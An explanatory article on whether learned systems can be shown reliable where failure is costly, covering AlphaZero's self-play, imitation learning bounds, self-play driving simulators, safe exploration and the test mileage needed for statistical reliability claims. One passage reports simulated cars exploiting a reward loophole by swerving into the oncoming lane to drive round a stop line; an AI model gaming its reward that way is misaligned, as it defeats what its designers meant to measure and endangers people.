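# Whether learned systems can be shown to be reliable where failure is costly and simulation is hard

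## How learning to play a board game differs from learning to drive

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data or experience rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers build learned systems to play games, steer cars, control robots and aircraft, and help doctors choose treatments. A mistake in a game is harmless, but a mistake on a road or in a hospital can kill someone, so the people who release such a system and the authorities who license it need evidence that it will seldom fail.

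Evidence that a learned system is reliable is much easier to get for a game than for a car. A program that learns Go practises in a simulator, which stands in for the real environment, and the simulated board is exactly like the board it will later play on. A program that learns to drive can crash harmlessly in simulated traffic, but that traffic only approximates real traffic. If it practises on real roads instead, it can cause real crashes.

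### AlphaZero's practice games

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with no human games to copy. It learned by self-play, which means it played both sides of every game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the method.

At its centre is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. For any board position the network produces a probability for each move, written p, and a forecast v of the final result. Before each move the program runs a search. It uses the rules to follow 800 simulated lines of play, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has so far neglected, and the counts of which moves it visited give an improved set of move probabilities, π. The program picks its move from π. When the game ends,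 the rules supply the outcome z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training then adjusts θ to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared term grows when the network wrongly predicts who will win. The middle term grows when its move probabilities differ from those the search produced, and the last term keeps the parameters small. The improved network then plays the next games, and the process repeats.

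This is a form of reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and error so that actions that lead to reward become more likely. For a car, the reward might increase with progress towards the destination and decrease with collisions. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. A driving policy could take in the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and output a steering angle and a braking force. Training also requires exploration, which means trying actions whose results are unknown and learning from them, including from failures. AlphaZero explored by adding random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search. A car explores when it pulls into a narrower gap than any it has tried before, and it will sometimes collide because the gap is too narrow.

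Google DeepMind (2018) explained that the untrained network played completely at random. It then played 44 million games of chess in 9 hours, 24 million of shogi in 12 hours and 21 million of Go in 34 hours, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. For Go, that is about 170 games a second. Every game of Go has a loser, so training produced about 21 million defeats in a day and a half, with no expense beyond the computing.

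AlphaZero trained on 21 million games of Go. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey 2023* (2024) found that American drivers averaged 2.43 trips, 29.1 miles and 60.7 minutes at the wheel per day, or about 12 miles and 25 minutes a trip. If one trip stands for one game, AlphaZero's training is roughly equivalent to 250 million miles and 1,000 years of non-stop driving. The distance alone would not make this impractical, since American drivers together cover it in under an hour, and a thousand cars running day and night could cover it in a year.

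Learning to drive by trial and error on real roads would cause too many crashes. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) puts the human rate at one police-reported crash per 800,000 km (about 500,000 miles) across the United States, and as many as one per 24,800 km in San Francisco. A learner that matched human drivers from the first mile would have about 500 crashes over the 250 million miles at the national rate, and about 16,000 at the San Francisco rate. No learner starts at that level, and the simulated drivers in the same paper behaved randomly at first and crashed frequently. If even one training trip in a hundred ended in a collision, there would be 210,000 collisions. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said in an interview published by O'Reilly as *Chapter 6. YANN LECUN* that a person learns to drive in about 15 hours without hitting anything,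 while a car trained by the reinforcement learning of the time would have to drive off cliffs 10,000 times first.

A learning system can make its dangerous driving mistakes in simulation. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple, 2025) applied self-play to driving, with a single network controlling every car, cyclist and pedestrian in the simulator. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in under 10 days. At less than $5 per million km, the run cost under $8,000. The amount of practice is therefore no longer an obstacle in simulation, but it is a separate question whether that practice teaches a system to drive on real roads.

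### What the game has and the road lacks

In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said that a problem suits this kind of learning when it has a huge space of possibilities to search, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator (Hassabis, 2024). The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), said the environment should be resettable, efficient and rewardable, meaning that the learner can start again, make many attempts, and get a score for each. To assess reliability, it helps to divide these criteria a little more finely, into five properties.

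| | Go | Driving | Flying | Medical treatment | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, known rules | Yes | No | In part | No | In part |
| Free failures | Yes | No | No | No | Seldom |
| Clear measure of success | Yes | In part | In part | In part, often late | Often |
| Fast, unlimited repetition | Yes | Only in simulation | Only in simulation | No | Only in simulation |
| Test environment identical to the one in use | Yes | No | No | No | Rarely |

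AlphaZero had perfect knowledge of the rules and relied on it heavily, since each of those 800 lines of play required knowing exactly which position follows from which move. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, points out that a chess player cannot control the opponent's moves, just as a car cannot control other vehicles, pedestrians or the weather. The rules of chess define every reply the opponent could make, but nobody can list everything that might happen on a street. A driver generally does not know where others intend to go, parked vans hide children, and sensors add noise. DeepMind later built a program that learned the same board games without being given the rules, but it still practised on a board that followed those rules exactly, and driving has no equivalent.

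Losing a board game does no damage, and the next game starts afresh. Most reinforcement learning algorithms need millions of interactions. On physical machines, according to *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025), these take time and wear out hardware, and an unsafe action during learning can do irreversible damage. A robot arm that drops a plastic block in a laboratory does almost no harm, but an aircraft that stalls near the ground can crash. Medicine is the hardest case, because a doctor who has given a patient one drug cannot go back and try the other from the same starting point.

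Go ends in a win or a loss. Good driving has no such score, and researchers' tests measure it differently. In CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the penalty for running a red light is nearly as large as the penalty for hitting another vehicle. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues noted that the scoring of nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded drives, ignores red lights and strongly rewards forward progress. A learner will also exploit any loophole in the score. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars at the University of Tartu with a penalty for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction. They inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and estimated that in 16% of them the car had swung into the oncoming lane and driven round the end of the line. Most of the remaining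 84% arose because CARLA, unlike the Tartu simulator, penalised a car that had crossed the line legally but was not yet fully inside the junction when the light changed.

The simulation gap is the difference between how a system behaves in a simulator and in the real world. A car that brakes perfectly on simulated asphalt may slide on a real wet leaf. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that a simulator gentler than the world hides failures and creates false confidence, while one that is harsher or simply wrong produces false alarms, so engineers spend their time on defects of the simulator. Faster simulators tend to have a wider gap. According to *Pictura* (2026), a paper on an alternative that gives the car a camera-like view, the simulators fast enough for self-play give each car the exact positions and speeds of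 the objects around it, which few if any on-board sensors can supply.

Even a perfect simulator of one town would cover only that town. A system's operating domain is the set of places, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to work. The Tartu group trained on a detailed map of their own city, with 436 km of drivable lanes, because they intend to run a real car there. When they tried the policy on CARLA's maps, it sometimes stopped halfway round a tight turn that it had room to complete. They suspect that the training map contained no turns like these. If so, this is an example of distribution shift, a change between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it later meets. A car trained in summer would also face distribution shift when it first drove in snow. The rules and board of Go do not change in this way, although a new opponent can still bring unfamiliar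 positions.

Few practical problems suit learned systems much better than driving does. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) finds the same difficulties across the real-world tasks it considers: good simulators are rare, systems are random and change over time, safety constraints are strong, and operation is slow or expensive. Some of these difficulties have eased since 2019, as the Apple training run shows for speed and cost, but faster simulators have not made failures on the road less serious.

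### Good on average, rarely wrong, and known to be so

Discussions of learned systems often treat three questions as one: whether the system performs well on average, whether it fails rarely enough, and whether anyone can know this before release.

AlphaZero shows how much the first two can differ. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018) that it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. That is a strong average result. But a car that crashed on 6 of every 1,000 trips, at 12 miles a trip, would crash about every 2,000 miles. That is some 250 times the national rate for human drivers given above, and the average American driver who owned such a car would have an accident every ten weeks. The comparison is loose, since losing to a champion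 is not much like hitting a parked car, but a failure rate that is very good in chess would be unacceptable in driving.

The failure rate is the expected number of specified failures per unit of exposure. Human drivers nationally have about 2 police-reported crashes per million miles. Reliability is the probability that a system works without a specified failure over a given exposure, in stated conditions. If the failure rate λ is constant, the reliability over an exposure t is e^(−λt), so a car with 2 crashes per million miles has about a 98% chance of driving 10,000 miles without one. Both measures depend on what counts as a failure and on the operating domain, so a rate measured on dry suburban roads is a poor guide to the rate in a city in winter.

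The acceptable failure rate is partly a choice, and for some uses it is very low. Sifakis puts the requirement for safety-critical systems at around 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or about one failure in 11,000 years of continuous operation. He holds that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee this.

A system's failure rate is a separate matter from whether anyone can measure it before release. A car may be safer than any human driver without its makers being able to show it, and a spotless test record may only mean that the tests were short. AlphaZero's developers could settle most doubts by playing another thousand games in the same environment the program would always face, although other Go programs have since turned out to have weaknesses that ordinary play did not reveal. Carmakers have a much harder task, because showing by road tests alone that a car's fatality rate is comparable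 to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that those tests expose other road users to the failures they are meant to find. A change to the software can then require new evidence.

We focus here on this last question of what could count as good grounds for trusting a learned system before people's safety depends on it.

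## What a learner misses when it cannot practise by failing

The safest way to train a driving program is imitation learning, in which the program copies people who already drive well. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, engineers record what expert drivers saw and did, then train a network to produce the same steering and braking from the same view. Nobody has to define good driving, and training causes no crashes. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, say cloning is still the dominant way to train networks that turn camera images directly into a planned path. Cloning's weakness is that experts seldom make mistakes, so their recordings seldom show how to recover from one.

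### How small errors grow

Suppose a car trained to imitate expert drivers drifts half a metre towards the kerb. The experts rarely drifted that far, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back to the middle of the lane. The network's next action is therefore more likely to be wrong, and a wrong action takes the car further from anything in the recordings. This is distribution shift caused by the car's own steering rather than by a change of city or weather.

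Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Let a drive consist of T decisions, each costing between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the probability that the network departs from the expert's choice in the situations that experts meet. If J is the expected total cost of a drive, then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The square appears because a mistake can affect every later decision. At each of the T decisions, the car has a chance ε of making its first mistake. It may then be somewhere no expert went, where ε no longer describes its error rate, and each of the remaining decisions, up to T of them, may cost 1.

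A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 1,000 in a 100-second drive. If its network departs from the expert once in 10,000 decisions (ε = 0.0001), the bound is 1,000² × 0.0001 = 100, equivalent to doing the worst possible thing for a tenth of the drive. For a drive twice as long, the bound is 400. Most cloned cars will do better. Even a car that never recovered from its first mistake would average about 48 bad decisions in the 100-second drive, because it has a 9.5% chance of making a mistake and, when it does, about half the drive remains on average. But *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that quadratic growth does occur on some problems.

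### Letting the learner drive

The bound is much lower if the learner trains on the situations it gets itself into. Ross and colleagues showed that in this case

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself encounters, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, the bound is 0.1, compared with 100.

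That improvement depends on u being small, which means that an expert could quickly repair any single mistake. An expert could do so after drifting within a lane, but not after pulling out in front of a lorry. Practising on its own mistakes therefore helps a learner most with those that are easiest to repair. In the worst case u is as large as T, and with u = 1,000 the bound is 100 again.

Their method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), starts by cloning the expert. The learner then drives, perhaps with the expert in control some of the time, and the program records every situation it reaches. The expert says what they would have done in each one. The program adds these answers to the earlier data and trains a new policy, which drives in the next round. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has a cost within uTε of the expert's, plus a constant that does not grow with T, so the figure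 of 0.1 is slightly lower than DAgger's guarantee. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the video games Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros, where a half-trained driver can leave the track without hurting anyone, but on a public road the same procedure would put that driver in traffic.

Later theoretical results differ on when such practice is necessary. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analysed cloning with a different training penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the expert's action. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability 1 − δ the squared distance between the learner's whole drives and the expert's is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| the number of policies the training could choose from. T does not appear in this bound, so more demonstrations might substitute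 for practice. But a steering angle is continuous, unlike a move in Go, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proved that with continuous actions errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in smooth and stable systems, if the learned policy is of a simple kind. In unstable systems, where a small deviation grows by itself, as when a car reverses with a trailer, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out such growth.

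Rowe and colleagues compared the methods directly by training one network design in three ways in a fast simulator. They adapted each version to real camera images and tested it in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator built from recorded streets. Cloning scored 18.6, DAgger scored 30.1, and a version of DAgger in which the learner controlled every car scored 33.2. The expert was another program, which could answer millions of questions. In one example where the cars started close to the edge of the road, the cloned car steered back too little and left the road, while the car that had practised slowed down and returned to its lane. None of these drivers was good, since even the best completed only about half of its routes on average. But the ranking is what the theory predicts, and cloning stopped improving after about 100 million steps of training data.

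### Penalising crashes as well as copying

Cloning also treats a scrape along a parked van much like any other small departure from the expert's path. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, tried to correct this by adding a penalty for danger. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used ten-second segments from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. A separate network, trained on human labels, estimated how likely each segment was to end in a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planning programs re-drove it in simulation. With these estimates, the researchers could test the hardest 1% of segments separately.

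Their method, BC-SAC, rewards the learner for matching the recorded driver and penalises it for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. They compared it with cloning, reinforcement learning alone, and MGAIL, an imitation method in which the learner practises in the simulator but is not explicitly penalised for collisions. The failure rates below are for versions trained on the hardest 10% of the data, and show the percentage of segments in which the car hit something or left the road.

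| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest driving segments, MGAIL, which practises without a collision penalty, had about a quarter fewer failures than behaviour cloning. BC-SAC, which adds the penalty, had 38% fewer failures than MGAIL. Over all segments, though, BC-SAC was no better than MGAIL and made less progress, so some of its apparent caution may just be slowness.

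The other road users in these tests were recordings, which could not react. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 of BC-SAC's failures and found that in 15 of them, a recorded vehicle ran into the car BC-SAC was driving, which was no longer where the human driver had been. The tests show that an explicit penalty helps in rare, dangerous situations, but the absolute failure rates are a poor guide to performance on a real street.

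### Self-play on simulated roads

The Apple system described earlier was trained without recordings of human driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave every simulated road user its own randomly weighted mix of rewards, so some drove cautiously, others ran red lights, and a few drove against traffic.

A single network controlled all the cars and learned by failing. In one diagnostic test, an accident blocked all but one lane of a highway. After 100 million steps of training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion steps, they avoided collisions but could not merge across several lanes. It took 100 billion steps, or about 90 million km of driving, for every car to get through reliably.

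The finished policy beat the best specialist programs on three benchmarks it had not trained on: CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator that uses scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes, none of which the developers judged avoidable, and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenes, of which they blamed the policy for five. These results are impressive, although the developers assessed fault themselves. Each Waymax scene covered less than 100 metres, so five avoidable collisions amount to more than one per 900 km, whereas human drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per 800,000 km. The comparison is imperfect because the scenes include many merges, unprotected turns and encounters with pedestrians, and a simulated contact is not the same as a police-reported crash, but the gap is still large.

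The paper's best-known figure, an average of 17.5 years of driving (over 3 million km) between incidents, is much more favourable. But every road user in that test ran the same policy, and the researchers had set them all to put safety first and reduced the random disturbances to their movements. The figure shows that these drivers can avoid one another. According to the paper, no claim about the physical world can follow until someone transfers such policies to real vehicles.

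Several groups have since extended this work. In *TerraZero* (2026), Wu, Rangesh and colleagues at the simulation company Applied Intuition trained a policy on real street maps and added hazards that Apple's simulator lacked, including construction zones, clusters of crashed vehicles and jaywalkers. The policy used no human demonstrations and ranked first on both a standard set of nuPlan scenes and InterPlan, a set of rarer and more difficult encounters. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using the same approach to prepare the company's autonomous trucks for rare events.

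The other drivers may not need to be copies of the learner. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage for self-play over training a single car among recorded and rule-following traffic.

Copies can also agree on habits that no human shares. This does not matter in Go, where a winning move is good whoever is playing, but drivers have to predict one another. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence from human behaviour one of the main challenges for using self-play on real roads. Sisask and colleagues at Tartu found a clear case of it when they set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the give-way lines from the cars changed the outcome in only one encounter. A human on the main road would expect the other car to wait,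 and the two could well collide. At pedestrian crossings, the policy drove in front of someone already walking across in 15% of tests. The Tartu networks were a tenth the size of Apple's and trained on far less driving, so a larger system might behave better.

A small amount of human driving data corrects much of this. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving, then trained a policy by self-play with a penalty for straying too far from that model's choices. Among recorded human traffic, the policy caused a collision in 0.7% of scenes, compared with 2.1% for pure self-play and 1.6% for an imitation system trained on 52 days of driving. Its collisions were also milder, with 2% involving a change of speed above 15 mph, compared with 23% for pure self-play. On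 the 200 most difficult scenes, the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

### Exploring without a catastrophe

Some learning has to take place on real machines, and research on safe exploration asks how a learner can try unfamiliar actions there without doing serious harm. One approach puts a limit on expected harm into the training objective. The learner maximises its expected total reward, E[Σ rₜ], subject to

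E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

where cₜ is the harm done at step t and d is the amount the designers will tolerate per drive. If each collision costs 1 and d is 0.001, the finished policy may crash once in 1,000 drives. At 12 miles a drive, that is about 40 times the national human rate. Matching human drivers would require d to be about 0.000024, and the learner would need a huge number of drives to find out whether it was meeting so low a limit. The limit also describes the policy at the end of training. A learner that starts with no knowledge of harm has to estimate it from what happened when it tried each action, so it will exceed the limit on the way.

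No algorithm can avoid every catastrophe without some prior knowledge of danger. Imagine two roads that look identical to the learner, each leading to a bridge. One bridge is the quickest way into town, and the other will collapse under the car. A learner with no further information must behave the same way on both. If it tries the bridges, it will be destroyed, and if it avoids them, it will never learn the quick route. The missing knowledge could come from a map, a weight limit or a person who knows the bridge. It could also be an assumption that danger increases gradually, which would let a car test its brakes gently on an icy road before relying on them.

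In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a human watched a reinforcement learning program play Atari video games for four hours and blocked actions that would have led to a catastrophe. A second program learned to imitate the human's decisions and then took over the blocking. When the catastrophes were simple, this prevented all of them without affecting what the game-playing program learned. An ordinary learner failed because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new experience. Once a program has learned to avoid a danger, it stops encountering it and can then forget to avoid it.

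Saunders and colleagues calculated that their method would take too much human labour to scale to more complex environments. In driving, for example, a supervisor beside a learner already as safe as an average driver would have a police-reported crash to prevent only about once every 17,000 hours, or more than eight working years. There would be many more near misses to learn from, but a supervisor who rarely has to act may not act in time.

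People still supervise much of the training on physical robots. The original DAgger is poorly suited to this because, as *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) explains, constantly switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes the robot oscillate. A variant, HG-DAgger, lets the expert take control when the robot enters an unsafe state and hand control back afterwards. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF, which penalises the learner when the human takes over, so the learner can benefit even if the human's correction is poor. *UniIntervene++* trains a program to decide when to intervene, but keeps a human ready to take over if the program fails.

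### Whether logs and simulators are enough

A car may never need to explore on real roads, because companies have recorded vast amounts of human driving and self-play can supply the collisions that the recordings lack. The results above support much of this argument. Cars learned to merge, recover from drifting and handle dense traffic through simulated practice, so teaching these skills doesn't require real crashes. In one set of tests, half an hour of human driving removed two thirds of the remaining at-fault collisions.

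The argument is weaker for rare hazards. Recordings contain few of them, so cloning handles them less well. When Lu and colleagues trained a policy by cloning on their full dataset, it failed on 4.35% of all segments but 9.74% of the hardest 1%. Self-play can produce new combinations of the vehicles, people and rules in its simulator, but not a kind of hazard that the simulator lacks. TerraZero has construction zones because Wu and colleagues added them. The simulator that Rowe and colleagues used has no debris, unusual obstacles or bad weather, so a car cannot learn from practising in it how to handle a mattress on a motorway. The designers' list of hazards is a form of prior knowledge, with the limits that the bridge example illustrates.

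A learned system has even less to learn from in medicine than in driving, because no simulator predicts the course of a patient's illness as reliably as driving simulators predict the movement of cars, and patient records mostly cover treatments that doctors already thought sensible.

Every driving score in this section also came from a simulator, which leaves open whether simulated traffic is realistic enough for the scores to count as evidence about real driving. Recordings and self-play have made it largely unnecessary to train for common situations by deliberate trial and error on the road, but they cannot reveal which hazards the designers left out. A car finds those hazards by driving on real roads, and until it has met them it needs a supervisor, a low speed or some other way to limit the harm from its first mistake.

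## How much failure-free operation a reliability claim needs

The most direct evidence of a car's reliability is a long distance driven on real roads without a failure. Such a record can show that the failure rate is probably below some limit, but not that the car will never fail. The lower the limit, the longer the record has to be, and for deaths on the road or in the air it becomes impractically long.

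### A test with no failures

Suppose a car has a probability F of failing in any given mile, and what happens in one mile does not affect the next. Its reliability over one mile is R = 1 − F, and its chance of driving n miles without a failure is Rⁿ. To claim with confidence level C that the reliability is at least R, the test must be so long that a car with a reliability of exactly R would get through it with a probability of only 1 − C. So

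Rⁿ = 1 − C, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is very nearly −3, and when failures are rare, ln(R) is very nearly −F. The failure-free distance required is therefore about 3/F, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that a car fails less than once in a million miles takes three million miles without a failure. Showing that a Go program loses fewer than one game in a million likewise takes three million games without a loss, or about five hours of play at the speed AlphaZero generated its training games.

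*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the American research institute RAND, applied this formula to road deaths. It compared driverless cars with human drivers, using the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to do this. Driverless-taxi fleets are now much larger, so they could cover the same distance in less time.

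The 95% confidence level means that a car with a death rate above the human one would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The probability that a car which has passed is safe also depends on how plausible its safety was before the test.

Even cars safer than human drivers often fail a test of 275 million miles without a death. Human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance, so a car exactly as safe as they are has only a 5% chance of passing. A car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and a car ten times as safe has a 74% chance. If one death occurs, the same claim requires about 435 million miles in total.

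### Measuring a rate or an improvement

A regulator may want to know the death rate itself, not just that it is below a limit. The relative uncertainty of an estimated rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of deaths observed. Estimating the rate to within 20% at 95% confidence therefore takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

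Proving an improvement is harder still. If λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ the car's true rate, the distance needed at 95% confidence is

n = λ₁ ((1.645 + z) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where z depends on how likely the test should be to detect a real improvement. For a car 20% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculated that 5 billion miles would give a 50% chance of detecting the difference (z = 0), and 11 billion miles an 80% chance (z = 0.842). Their results for more frequent events are much more manageable.

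| What the test should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the benchmark, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detection | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

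Evidence about crashes therefore becomes available long before evidence about deaths. Crash rates can be a misleading guide to death rates, because a car could have fewer minor collisions than human drivers but more fatal ones, for example if it parked perfectly but sometimes failed to see pedestrians at night.

Even these distances are underestimates, because the calculation assumes that the human benchmark is fixed and exactly known. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and drivers fail to report many crashes.

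### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has a stricter target than driving. A catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that this target is not excessive. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

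They asked what a person with no prior knowledge should believe about a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. If the failure rate is λ, the chance of surviving that long is e^(−λt₀). Treat every value of λ as equally likely at the outset, then weight each value by how well it explains the clean record. The chance of surviving a further time t is the weighted average of e^(−λt):

∫e^(−λ(t₀+t))dλ / ∫e^(−λt₀)dλ = t₀ / (t + t₀)

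After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. To have a 50% chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours, or 114,000 years, without failing, and a 90% chance requires nine billion hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion without assuming anything about prior beliefs. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate well.

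Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could repair each fault as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the failure rate kept falling at that pace, the program would meet the flight target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. The frequent faults appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

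Regulators have responded in different ways. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, explain that Western aviation authorities keep the target of one failure in a billion hours but do not ask manufacturers to demonstrate it for design faults, including those in software. Manufacturers instead show that they followed good development practices. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, so a plant needed other layers of protection. By the rule of three, 30,000 successful test demands could support a claim at that level, which is a practical number of tests.

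### What prior evidence can add

One objection to these calculations is that engineers already know something about an aircraft before they test it. They have reviewed the design, tested the parts and built similar systems. A Bayesian calculation can include this evidence through the prior, the set of probabilities an assessor gives to different failure rates before the test begins.

A strong prior shortens the test, but the final claim rests mostly on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an assessor who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants to claim an even chance that the system will run for a million hours without failure. The assessor must in effect believe this before testing. A good track record is not enough to justify such a belief. If a development method has succeeded on all of its n previous projects, and the assessor started with no opinion of it, the chance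 that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next project still has about an 8% chance of failure.

It is also hard to write down a complete prior honestly, because it requires a probability for every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some target. Many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest final confidence.

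Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this method to the RAND example. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that a car's death rate is at most ε, a hundredth of the human rate p. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of the probability lies on a rate barely above p, because that is the unsafe car most likely to get through the test. The odds that the car is safe start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds by about e^(n(p − ε)), so the distance required is

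n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

That is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With only 10% prior confidence, the distance rises to 476 million.

The reduction in test driving comes entirely from the prior, and an assessor who began with 95% confidence would need no test driving. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from a separate safety system that stops the car when the learned software fails and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. Such a system could reasonably provide some confidence, but it is much harder to see how it could justify 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, because the safety system also has to recognise danger correctly.

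A single death greatly increases the distance required. With the same 90% prior, and assuming that no car can have a death rate below one per 10¹⁵ miles, their formula gives a total of about 1.6 billion miles after one death. In the worst case, the assessor's 90% confidence was in a car so safe that it would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car is not that safe.

Small doubts about the prior evidence also matter more than they seem to. In an example Strigini (2025) gave at a workshop, 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights, and the other 10% have one in 100 flights. A passenger who boards a new model without knowing which group it belongs to faces a risk of about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the certification was wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo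 and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases in which such assessments were badly wrong.

### When the software or the surroundings change

The calculations so far assume that the system in use is the one that completed the test. But developers update driving software, often because a test has revealed a fault, and the fix may introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability, and running the new version for a long time seems to be the only way to be confident in a fix. In some large systems, repairs eventually become as likely to make the software worse as better.

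Retraining a learned system could be riskier than repairing ordinary code. A programmer can sometimes confine a repair to one part of a program, but retraining a network can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault, as happens in catastrophic forgetting. Miles driven by the old version therefore count towards the new version's reliability claim only if there is separate evidence that the new version is no worse.

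Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles a new version must drive, given that evidence. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. The new version needs no further testing if the assessor is certain that it is at least as safe. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure is more than twice what the old version needed, because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version was extremely safe but has only 80% confidence that the new one is at least as safe as the old. The same figures apply to an unchanged car that moves to a new city.

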